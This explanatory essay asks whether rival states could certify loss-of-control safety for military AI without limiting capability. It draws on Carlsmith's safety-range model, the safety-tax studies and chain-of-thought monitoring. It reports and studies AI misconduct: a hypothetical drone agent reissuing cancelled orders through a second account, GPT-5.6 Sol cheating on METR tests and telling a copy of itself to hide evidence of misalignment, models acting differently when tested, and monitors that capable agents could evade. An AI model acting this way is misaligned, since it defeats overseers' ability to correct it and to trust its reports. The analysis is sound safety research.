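# Whether loss-of-control safety for advanced AI can be separated from capability restraint

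## What safety, restraint and certification mean here

Military AI consists of AI systems that a state's armed forces develop or use. It already includes command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to build on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Governments have often dealt with dangerous weapons through arms control, which restricts what states may develop, test, produce, deploy or use. The New START treaty, for example, limited American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that it may be too early for such limits on AI, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, a milder Cold War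 tool that lowers risk through transparency and cooperation without setting limits.

Some proposals for military AI are mild in the same sense. A state would certify that it runs its military AI safely, without declaring how capable it is. Suppose two rival militaries refuse any limit on capability but would both sign such a certificate. Does the certificate avoid the problem that makes limits so hard to agree on?

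A state that declares a limit on its AI capabilities and secretly exceeds it gets ahead of a rival that kept its word, and both sides know this. Safety seemed more promising because no military wants to lose control of its own AI, so a state that faked its safety would endanger itself first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accordingly finds more international consensus on avoiding loss of control than on other notions of AI safety, such as freedom from bias. But if being safe also means being weaker, each side again has reason to fear that the other will cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes this as the fear that an adversary will exploit one's own caution by cutting corners.

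### Loss of control, and how it differs from misuse

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. Suppose an air force uses an AI agent to assign patrols to surveillance drones. The agent sends drones across a border that the commander told it to respect, and when the duty officer cancels the orders, the agent reissues them through a second account. If the agent had instead misread a map and then obeyed the cancellation, it would have made an error, but the air force would still be in control.

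Published definitions differ, mostly over how bad and how permanent the situation has to be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, prefer a scale with three degrees: deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. The drone agent would probably sit somewhere in the lower two. A certificate between rivals would need to cover those degrees as well, since one side's runaway drones could start a war long before anything became irreversible. (Defence documents also use "loss of control" for an adversary seizing a weapon, which is a different matter.)

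Loss of control does not require an AI that is plotting anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to remain possible even if someone solves the problem of giving AI the right goals. People can also lose control passively, by handing over so many decisions, of such complexity, that oversight stops being practical. Armed forces look especially exposed to this risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a race for military advantage may push states to make their systems as autonomous as they can.

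Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) on 12 language models, in which simulated agents launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. There were positive findings, but no study gave strong grounds for thinking its results apply to real deployment. The review also covers systems only up to mid-2025, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues already consider a generation old.

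Misuse is a separate danger from loss of control. If a colonel orders the patrol agent to guide a strike on a refugee column and the agent complies, the result is an atrocity even though the agent remained under control. The two dangers are usually classified separately. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the main international scientific assessment of AI risk puts malicious use in one category and loss of control in another, among malfunctions. Some tests are useful for both. Uuk and colleagues give the example of autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, which would help both a runaway system and a saboteur.

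Safety practices carry over between loss of control and misuse less well than tests do. An off switch doesn't protect against someone who is misusing a system, because that person doesn't want to press it. A safeguard against misuse may even weaken control. Following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Uuk and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a system with more latitude to interpret harmful requests becomes harder for people to direct. The two problems do overlap in one case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that somebody could deliberately cause loss of control by releasing a highly autonomous system.

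### What a state would do, and what it would sign

A safety practice is anything a developer or military does to make loss of control less likely, from training and testing to limits on use. The air force might spend three months running its patrol agent on a closed network while staff officers try to provoke it into ignoring a cancelled order. It might write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Or it might adopt a deployment gate, a rule that nobody may use a model, or train it further, until it meets a stated safety condition. Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might let developers keep control even of a system with the wrong goals.

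Capability restraint means keeping what AI systems can do, what they are allowed to do, or how fast they improve below what the developer could achieve. For example, an air force practices restraint if it has the data and computing power to train a successor to its current AI system that plans entire air campaigns, but decides not to.

Safety and restraint overlap. A rule that the patrol agent may propose flights but never order them is a safety practice, and it also keeps the agent from doing everything it is capable of. Whether the two can be separated therefore depends on how much of the safety that works comes from practices in this overlap, which definitions alone cannot settle.

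A safety certificate is a formal statement by a national or international body that specified safety practices are in place. For example, an inspectorate might confirm that the air force tested every drone-tasking agent by an agreed procedure and can shut each one down within a minute. In a restraint declaration, a state says that it is keeping its capability within an agreed limit, for instance that it has no agent scoring above a set level on a test of campaign planning. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes devices that would let states prove both kinds of fact about how they use AI chips. A state could prove that a model has not exceeded some score on a capability test, or that it has exceeded some score on a safety test.

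In practice the documents may be less distinct. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists, among possible safety measures, ensuring that a model lacks particular capabilities such as autonomous replication. A certificate that includes this requirement contains a small restraint declaration. The nuclear precedent doesn't separate the two cleanly either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats a safeguards body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a non-proliferation regime as separate institutions. But it also notes that the real agency is backed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike the international bodies for aviation and shipping.

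Certifying a developer's practices also does not guarantee results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well current risk management works in the real world, and no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

### The safety range and the capability frontier

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on this subject in a personal capacity, gives the clearest account of how safety and restraint fit together. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) names three factors that help determine whether a civilisation avoids losing control of advanced AI. He defines safety progress as the civilisation's ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, risk evaluation as its ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development brings, and capability restraint as its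 ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

He then places AI systems on a single rough scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The goal is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

Suppose the air force can safely run agents that plan one patrol at a time, and its engineers are about to finish one that plans all air operations in a region. The frontier is then about to pass the edge of the safe range. The air force can try to move the edge outward by learning to shape the agent's motives better, restricting its options, or hardening the networks around it against attack. Until that work succeeds, it has to hold the new agent back. If the range had already included regional planning, the air force could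 have certified the agent and put it to work. On this picture, safety requires restraint only when the frontier would otherwise pass the edge.

Carlsmith's illustration is an expedition into a dark cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has melted, or to walk around it. Weak risk evaluation makes more restraint necessary. An air force that doesn't know exactly where its safety range ends has to stop short of its best guess, and that margin is also restraint, even if the agent would have been safe.

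Carlsmith calls this a toy model, and several of the things it leaves out matter for certificates:

- Safety comes in degrees. Somebody has to fix an acceptable probability of failure before there is an edge at all, and two rivals may fix different ones.
- A developer that could build a system safely may still build it unsafely. This is the gap that a certificate of practices would be meant to close.
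- Every developer has its own frontier and its own range. A careful air force gets little protection from its care if the air force across the border is careless.

Safety can also come from giving up the benefits of AI. An air force that scraps its agent, for example, is safe from it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines safety as avoiding a loss of control scenario and treats access to the benefits of advanced AI as a second goal. The claim to test is therefore about safety at a given level of capability. In an essay of March 2026, Carlsmith treats time as the scarce input, since safety progress takes time and restraint gives a developer more of it when the next system is arriving too soon. He expects the better regimes to apply restraint afresh at each new level of development, with a realistic way to earn permission to continue, and thinks a single long pause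 is the wrong model. A deployment gate works this way, because it doesn't limit capability while models pass and acts as restraint for as long as one fails.

### What a safety practice does to capability

A safety practice can add to capability, leave it alone, or take from it.

Some safety practices also add capability. If the air force trains its agent to grasp what a commander means by an ambiguous order, the agent becomes both less likely to do something unwanted and more useful. A capability gain that comes as a by-product of safety research is called a capability externality. Carlsmith notes that people who are frightened enough of alignment research leading to capability breakthroughs may not want a pause to be used for it. For certification, an externality mostly helps, because a state has no reason to skip a practice that makes it stronger.

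Other practices do not reduce the agent's capability. Tamper-proof logs of its orders require money and staff, but the agent still plans patrols as well as before. The same is true of hardening other military networks so that a runaway agent could do little to them.

The third group of measures takes capability away. In one case, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), countries agree on especially dangerous knowledge and filter it out of their training data. The paper rates this as moderately easy to do and harder to verify. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), such measures take away more as AI improves, because the capabilities that could let one state overwhelm another may emerge as a by-product of general progress. Guaranteeing their absence then means actively removing or suppressing them. In other cases, nobody yet knows how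 large the loss would be. Carlsmith includes the "competitiveness hit" from keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable by humans among the technical facts that developers cannot choose and have to discover.

A practice can reduce one kind of capability without affecting another. Underlying capability is what a developed model could do if nothing held it back. Fielded capability is what a state permits and equips its AI systems to do. The gap between them consists largely of affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and connections that operators give a system, such as internet access, credentials or control of equipment. Stix and colleagues base their approach on this gap because they judge that researchers understand too little about how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They focus on where a system is deployed, what it can reach and what it is authorised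 to do. (They separate permissions from affordances, but the two can be grouped together here.) If the air force takes away the patrol agent's authority to order flights, the agent's fielded capability drops but its underlying capability does not change.

Carlsmith's scale hides this because it counts affordances as part of capability. He also lists restricting an AI's options for rogue behaviour as an example of safety progress. Cutting the agent off from the drone network therefore counts as both safety progress and a step back from the capability frontier. Some of the disagreement over whether safety amounts to restraint probably comes from people classifying the same act differently.

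A rival would treat fielded and underlying capability differently. Fielded capability is what it would face immediately, and underlying capability is what it could face once somebody lifts the restrictions, which may not take long. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

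States also compare their capability with their rivals'. This relative capability can stay the same while absolute capability falls. If both air forces require an officer to approve every flight and each loses ten minutes, neither gains on the other. If only one keeps the rule, it falls ten minutes behind. A state that is well ahead can slow down alone and use the time for safety, staying ahead until its lead runs out. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead."

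A state without a lead depends on its rival keeping the same rules, and on noticing in time if the rival stops. The response window is the time a state has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. The window might be hours if the rival only has to restore a finished agent's permissions, but it could be months if the rival first has to train a more capable model.

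## The view that safety can be certified without restraint

Some people think that rivals could certify safety while refusing every limit on capability. They start from the fact that no military wants to lose control of its own AI. An air force can't use drones that have stopped taking orders, whether or not its neighbour runs its own drones well, so it has a reason to keep them under control even if it trusts nobody.

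A state that repairs a faulty shutdown switch is better off than before, even if its rival leaves its own broken. It would gain more if the rival made the repair too, but it has no reason to wait. Limits on weapons are different, because a state that scraps half its missiles while its rival scraps none is worse off.

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, similarly argues that the major militaries should cooperate on AI safety even while they distrust each other. Its opening example is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that can operate autonomously and that Russia aimed to field by 2027. CSET imagines one straying into another state's waters.

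Even if each state wants safety anyway, certification could serve two purposes. First, it could require more care than a state would take if it counted only its own losses. A catastrophe would not always strike first at the state that caused it. A lost Poseidon drone, for example, would endanger the nearest coast, and Russia would suffer mainly from what happened next. Second, certification could show neighbours how much care a state takes, which they can't see for themselves. Militaries tend to judge each other by the worst case, as CSET notes, so a well-tested drone fleet may look to neighbouring states like one that could go out of control at any time.

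Rivals have made agreements of roughly this kind. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese heads of state to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement left both countries free to build AI as capable as they liked. But it also covered keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which limits the capabilities they can deploy, so this precedent only partly supports the view.

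The argument also requires that the safety practices leave each state about as strong as it was, since a commander wants drones that can win as well as obey. Most of the dispute is about this premise.

### Institutions that check safety and set no ceiling

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes two institutions that would put this view into practice. The first, an International AI Agency, would write safety standards, monitor members' compliance, and help members get access to frontier AI. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would have a double mandate to spread the technology's benefits and guard against dangerous uses, so it would promote frontier development while trying to make it safe.

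Members of the second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state couldn't get around the restriction by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years at most. A state that later met the standards could resume buying advanced chips.

Neither institution limits how capable a compliant state may become. The nuclear label is slightly misleading here, because the real Non-Proliferation Treaty denies nuclear weapons to most of its members no matter how carefully they would handle them, while the AI version denies chips only to states that fail on safety.

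The details of the proposal weaken the separation between safety certification and restraint. The standards that the agency would harmonise may come to include advance approval of large training runs, which a regulator should refuse unless it is satisfied that the risks are low. An institution meant to promote development would then have restraint built into its standards. The nuclear agency is also an odd model for certifying armed forces. Its statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose, and its inspectors check whether civilian material is going into weapons, not whether the weapons are safe. The proposal also doesn't rely on rivals joining, since it describes an agency of American allies without China as more likely.

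The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an existing arrangement built on the same assumption. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and has controls meant to stop them from hacking or getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
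- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The first layer deals with loss of control fairly directly, but none of the four layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that five days later Trump announced a federal task force to keep America in the lead in AI. The administration evidently sees no conflict between the accord and that goal. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, making the same point at the signing: "Trust and innovation are not in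 conflict."

The accord shows that fierce competitors who disagree about slowing down will all sign a list of safety controls if it contains no limit. It is weaker evidence about rival states, because the six companies answer to one government, the commitment is voluntary, and no state certifies anything about its own forces. According to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of a slower pace among the signatories, called the accord only "a start".

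*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports on an appeal that the French presidency announced on 9 November 2026. It has the support of several governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models, and evaluations are meant to cover loss of control as well as malicious use. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Besides France, the article names the governments of Britain, Japan and Finland, which don't see one another as threats.

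The fullest recent statement of the view came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, two weeks before the accord. Amodei had proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Zuckerberg replied that companies already have enough reason to be careful because they face serious liability if their models cause harm. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at whatever pace safe training requires. As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

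On Zuckerberg's account, safety may still call for restraint, but each developer can decide on it alone, without an agreement between companies. Meta held back a product that it could have released, and he presents that as the right thing to do. He also came close to declaring restraint when he said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people and not to a race towards AI that improves itself, and that other labs could make the same commitment.

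The incentives he describes also apply only partly to armed forces. An air force has no customers to lose if its drones misbehave, and it is hard to sue. The remaining incentive is that commanders want weapons that obey them.

Jensen Huang goes further. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his argument that safety is an engineering matter and that humans can control AI systems because humans build them, which lessens the need for new regulation or a slowdown. The inference is weak, because people also build computer worms, and the creator of the 1988 Morris worm could not stop it once it had spread. But the engineering claim is worth testing separately, because if engineers can increase control without giving up capability, Huang's argument has the premise it was missing.

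### Whether a safer model is a more useful one

The technical argument is that a model is more valuable if people can direct it, so work on safety tends to add capability. Users won't want an agent that ignores their instructions, so a lab that neglects alignment falls behind. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes Zuckerberg calling trust and alignment "the most important capabilities" for distinguishing AI agents from each other.

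Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as their example of such a capability externality. A newly trained language model only continues text. If someone asks it how to reset a drone's navigation system, it may respond with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one in each. Developers use these choices to train a second model, a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because people prefer answers that are harmless and that do what the question asked, RLHF makes the model both less harmful and more useful.

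Bucknall and colleagues mention the example without measuring the gain. The example is favourable because a person can tell at a glance whether an answer is rude or misses the point. It is much harder to tell whether an agent that plans a month of air operations would accept being switched off.

In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits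 in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

The result depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts. METR's standard method counts them as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

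Someone who holds the technical argument can read this as a sign that misbehaviour makes a model less useful. An operator who asked for working code can't use a trick that fools the tests. By that standard, a model that appears able to do 270-hour tasks is about as useful as one that can do 11-hour tasks.

The figures don't show that training the model not to cheat would make it more useful. Someone would have to do that training and test the model again to find out. The retrained model might solve some of the tasks it had cheated on honestly, which would raise its score, or it might fail them. The training might also damage other abilities. METR warns that none of the three figures is a robust measurement of the model's abilities. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

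A rival state might also value the cheating. Extracting source code from a system meant to hide it takes skill, and a military cyber unit may want an agent that looks for any way in. The same tendency makes a model less useful to an operator who wants the job done as specified, but perhaps more useful to one who doesn't care about the method.

In explaining why it was not more alarmed, METR focused on capability because it thinks limited capability does more than good alignment to keep down the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. A safety certificate for GPT-5.6 Sol issued on these grounds would have rested largely on what the model could not yet do.

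### What safety training costs

Researchers have measured the opposite effect, where safety training makes a model worse at other things. They call it a safety tax or an alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$ (2026)* defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after. If performance holds steady or improves, there is no tax.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a public model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary language model to reason. They trained it further on 1,000 safety examples, in five passes, and compared two kinds of example. DirectRefusal examples follow a harmful question with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, while the reasoning in SafeChain examples is long and varied. They scored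 each version on three mathematics and science benchmarks and counted how often it gave a harmful answer to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |

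DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by about 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 7 points but removed only half of the harmful answers. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so the tradeoff was almost entirely in performance.

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second. Their other results suggest that its size depends heavily on the method. On a second model, derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, DirectRefusal lowered the score on a science benchmark by 15 points, while SafeChain lowered it by only one. They suspect that SafeChain did less damage there because a related DeepSeek model had generated its examples, so the text was already familiar. But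 SafeChain also improved safety less, cutting harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models (2026)* reviews several attempts to reduce the tax. One team filtered its safety examples from the output of an existing reasoning model, and another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while it trained the rest for safety. *SAVeR$^2$* proposes first training the model on examples of reasoning about safety, then picking training questions of moderate difficulty and training with verifiable rewards. Its publication in November 2026 suggests that researchers did not yet consider the tax solved. The trend still favours the view that safety is separable, since a tax that shrinks as methods improve looks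 more like an engineering problem than an unavoidable tradeoff.

These numbers may not bear on loss of control at all, because "safety" in these experiments means refusing harmful requests, which protects against misuse. Huang and colleagues even count a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful. An air force would probably remove much of this training, because it has no use for a planning agent that refuses to discuss weapons. It needs to know how much performance it loses by training the agent to accept a cancelled order, which refusal experiments don't measure. The results are therefore poor evidence on whether loss-of-control safety is separable, whether one cites the 31-point loss against it or the one-point loss for it.

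### Reasoning that developers leave out of training

One practice that does concern loss of control, monitoring a reasoning model's chain of thought, has a drawback that is hard to quantify. The chain of thought is the text in which the model works through a problem. As long as people can read it and it reflects what the model is actually doing, they have a chance to catch a bad plan before the model acts on it.

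Suppose the patrol agent writes in its chain of thought that it will falsely log a flight as completed because the inspector only looks at the log. If the engineers penalised the agent in training for writing this, it would probably stop writing such things. It might also stop faking the log, or it might continue. Someone who read the chain of thought afterwards couldn't tell which had happened.

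Developers who want to keep the chain of thought as evidence therefore don't train against it. They can still penalise a faked log that they discover by other means, but they give up a training signal that would show where the reasoning went wrong. A competitor who used that signal might sooner get a product that behaves better, or at least appears to. Carlsmith's "competitiveness hit" from readable reasoning would include this loss.

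METR credits OpenAI with holding to the practice for GPT-5.6 Sol, monitoring its internal use of the model closely, and sharing the incidents it found. In some of these, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was still somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the incidents, because a developer that catches overt cheating and concealment would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

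This complicates the claim that safer means more useful. Customers want the cheating gone as soon as possible, but a developer concerned about losing control may have to tolerate visible cheating for longer so that it can trust what it sees. The same problem makes safety harder to certify. An inspectorate that passed the model with the fewest observed incidents would favour a developer that had trained its model to hide its cheating.

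### Helping a rival, and trusting the machines more

If the technical argument is right and most safety work does add capability, a state may not want its rival to have that work. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two forms of this worry. Joint work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, when a state would rather gain alone, or it could help a trailing rival catch up. They add that cooperation can expose secrets, and that a rival could plant a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and later use it to feign compliance.

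The usual reply is that states can choose what they share. Bucknall and colleagues judge that research on verification and common protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, since a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Two air forces could agree that every drone-tasking agent must pass a shutdown test without telling each other how they train agents to pass it. Holders of the view also point out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that lock nuclear weapons.

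The reply works better for the text of a standard than for the testing behind it, because a certificate needs evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues put among the harder areas. The nuclear precedent is also an easy case. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, and a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. But a method that makes an agent reliably follow complicated orders may be very useful in battle.

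Capability externalities therefore help the case for certification less than they seem to. If a safety practice also makes a state stronger, the state will adopt it without a certificate and will be slow to share it. A certificate can add the most when a practice burdens the state, because the state's own interest in safety may not be enough to make it adopt the practice.

States may also use AI systems more if the systems are safer. This is called risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the brakes are good. CSET accepts that cooperation on safety could let competitors field military AI more quickly and effectively by making it more reliable. The extra use could cancel the gain in safety. Suppose the patrol agent gets out of control once in 10,000 flights and the air force flies it 1,000 times a year. The air force should expect one incident a decade. If better safety practices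 cut the rate to one in 100,000, and the commander now trusts the agent enough to send it on 20,000 flights a year, the air force should expect an incident every five years.

CSET does not estimate how strong this effect would be, and in any case the view's defenders can fairly answer that militaries might not keep their AI on the ground otherwise. CSET itself warns that militaries could rush to deploy unsafe or untested systems to get ahead, and 20,000 flights a year with the old agent would mean two incidents every year. The air force also benefits from the extra flights.

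A certifier could try to address the problem by approving the agent for a stated use, such as 1,000 patrols a year over the air force's own territory, and requiring a new safety case for anything beyond it. That would keep the risk down while the approval lasted. But it would also limit fielded capability, so a state that had refused every restraint declaration might well refuse this too.

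## The view that effective safety is restraint

Some people think that any measure strong enough to prevent loss of control will be a restraint, like a limit of 1,000 patrols a year on an air force. That limit is small, and an air force might hardly notice it, but they think the limits on AI will tighten as it becomes more capable. On their view, two rivals that refuse every restraint can certify only the practices that matter least.

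Several arguments point to this conclusion. They rest on different facts, so one can fail without bringing down the others.

### Safety work takes time

Carlsmith's March 2026 essay opens with the simplest argument for this view. Safety progress takes time, and a developer that lacks the time to make each new stage of AI safe before building it will eventually fail. So if capability advances faster than safety, the developer has to wait for safety to catch up before building the next stage.

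Suppose the air force's engineers finish a more capable patrol agent every six months, but need nine months to test each one and harden the networks around it. After two years they have four new agents, which require three years of safety work, and have done only two years of it. They can field agents they haven't finished checking, or they can hold each one back until the work is done. If they hold them back, a new agent enters service every nine months instead of every six, so the air force has slowed by a third without declaring a limit.

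Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this logic. They can deny that there is any realistic scenario in which humanity survives only by slowing down. If they admit one exists and still reject restraint, he says, their position for that scenario amounts to "our plan is to die". The argument is weaker for the smaller failures that a certificate between militaries would also cover. A state might reasonably accept some risk of a stray drone to get a better agent three months sooner.

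The best reply is that AI could do much of the safety work. If AI systems could test and harden each new agent in five months, the air force would never have to wait. Carlsmith puts great weight on this possibility because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but he adds that AI systems doing the research would need time too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. They point out that early systems may not be able to solve the hard problems, and that building more capable ones to help adds to the danger. AI systems used this way would also have to be aligned already, or controlled well enough to do useful work without being aligned.

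AI labour can also speed up capability research. If it doubles the speed of both capability and safety work, the engineers finish a new agent every three months but need four and a half months to check it, so they still fall behind. They could move some of the AI labour from capability to safety, but that would delay the next agent, which is restraint again. The reply succeeds fully only if safety work is easier to automate than capability work. That may be true of hardening networks, but less obviously true of finding out whether an agent would resist a shutdown.

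### Safety methods that depend on holding back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can hold back. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) They use Carlsmith's picture, in which the capability frontier has to stay within the safety range.

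Much safety research is risk evaluation, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or hidden goals. If an air force learns from a test that its new agent is likely to keep following cancelled orders but fields it anyway, the test has protected nobody. Methods that reveal what a system is doing while it runs also help only if somebody can act on the results.

Other methods stop working once a system is capable enough. AI control is a set of techniques for getting safe work out of a system even if its goals are wrong. The air force might use a weaker, trusted model to check every order from the patrol agent. This works as long as the agent isn't clever enough to get a bad order past the checker. The air force could upgrade the checker too, but then it would need a reason to trust the new one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that most researchers in the field admit that control works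 only up to some level of capability.

Racing also shortens the time available for safety research. If it doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. They make less progress at every level of capability and have less to rely on when AI reaches a dangerous level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fierce competition pulls both human and AI labour away from safety.

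Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set out the main reply, that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. Results from weak models may not hold for strong ones, and strong models can help with the research, so slowing capability would slow safety too. They answer partly that many dangers call for laws and political agreements, which faster AI progress doesn't speed up. That answer matters less for an air force trying to control its own agent, where much of the work is technical. Their point about time is a better answer, because a new model helps safety researchers only if they get to work with it before its successor arrives.

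Even so, the argument from risk evaluation shows only that a developer must be able and willing to stop. If an air force would ground any agent that failed its tests, but its agents always pass, it gives up no capability except what it loses to testing. The argument from control methods supports a stronger conclusion, that the developer must actually stop at the ceiling until it has a better method.

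### What engineers require of other dangerous machines

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reach a similar conclusion from nearly opposite premises. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and regard talk of existential risk from AI as speculative. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" while dropping the requirements that go with them. They argue that, by long-established engineering principles, many AI systems are too unsafe and insecure for military use.

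Engineers first decide how much risk is tolerable in a particular use, then gather evidence that the system stays within that limit. One scale they use has four safety integrity levels, which set how often a system may fail when needed. The system may fail between 1 and 10 times in 100 at the lowest level, and at most once in 10,000 at the highest.

To meet the highest level for cancelling drone orders, the air force would have to show with 95% confidence that the agent ignores fewer than one cancellation in 10,000. That would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, compared with about 30 for the lowest level. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to guarantee with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave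 differently. Even 30,000 trials without a failure might therefore not show how the agent would behave in real use.

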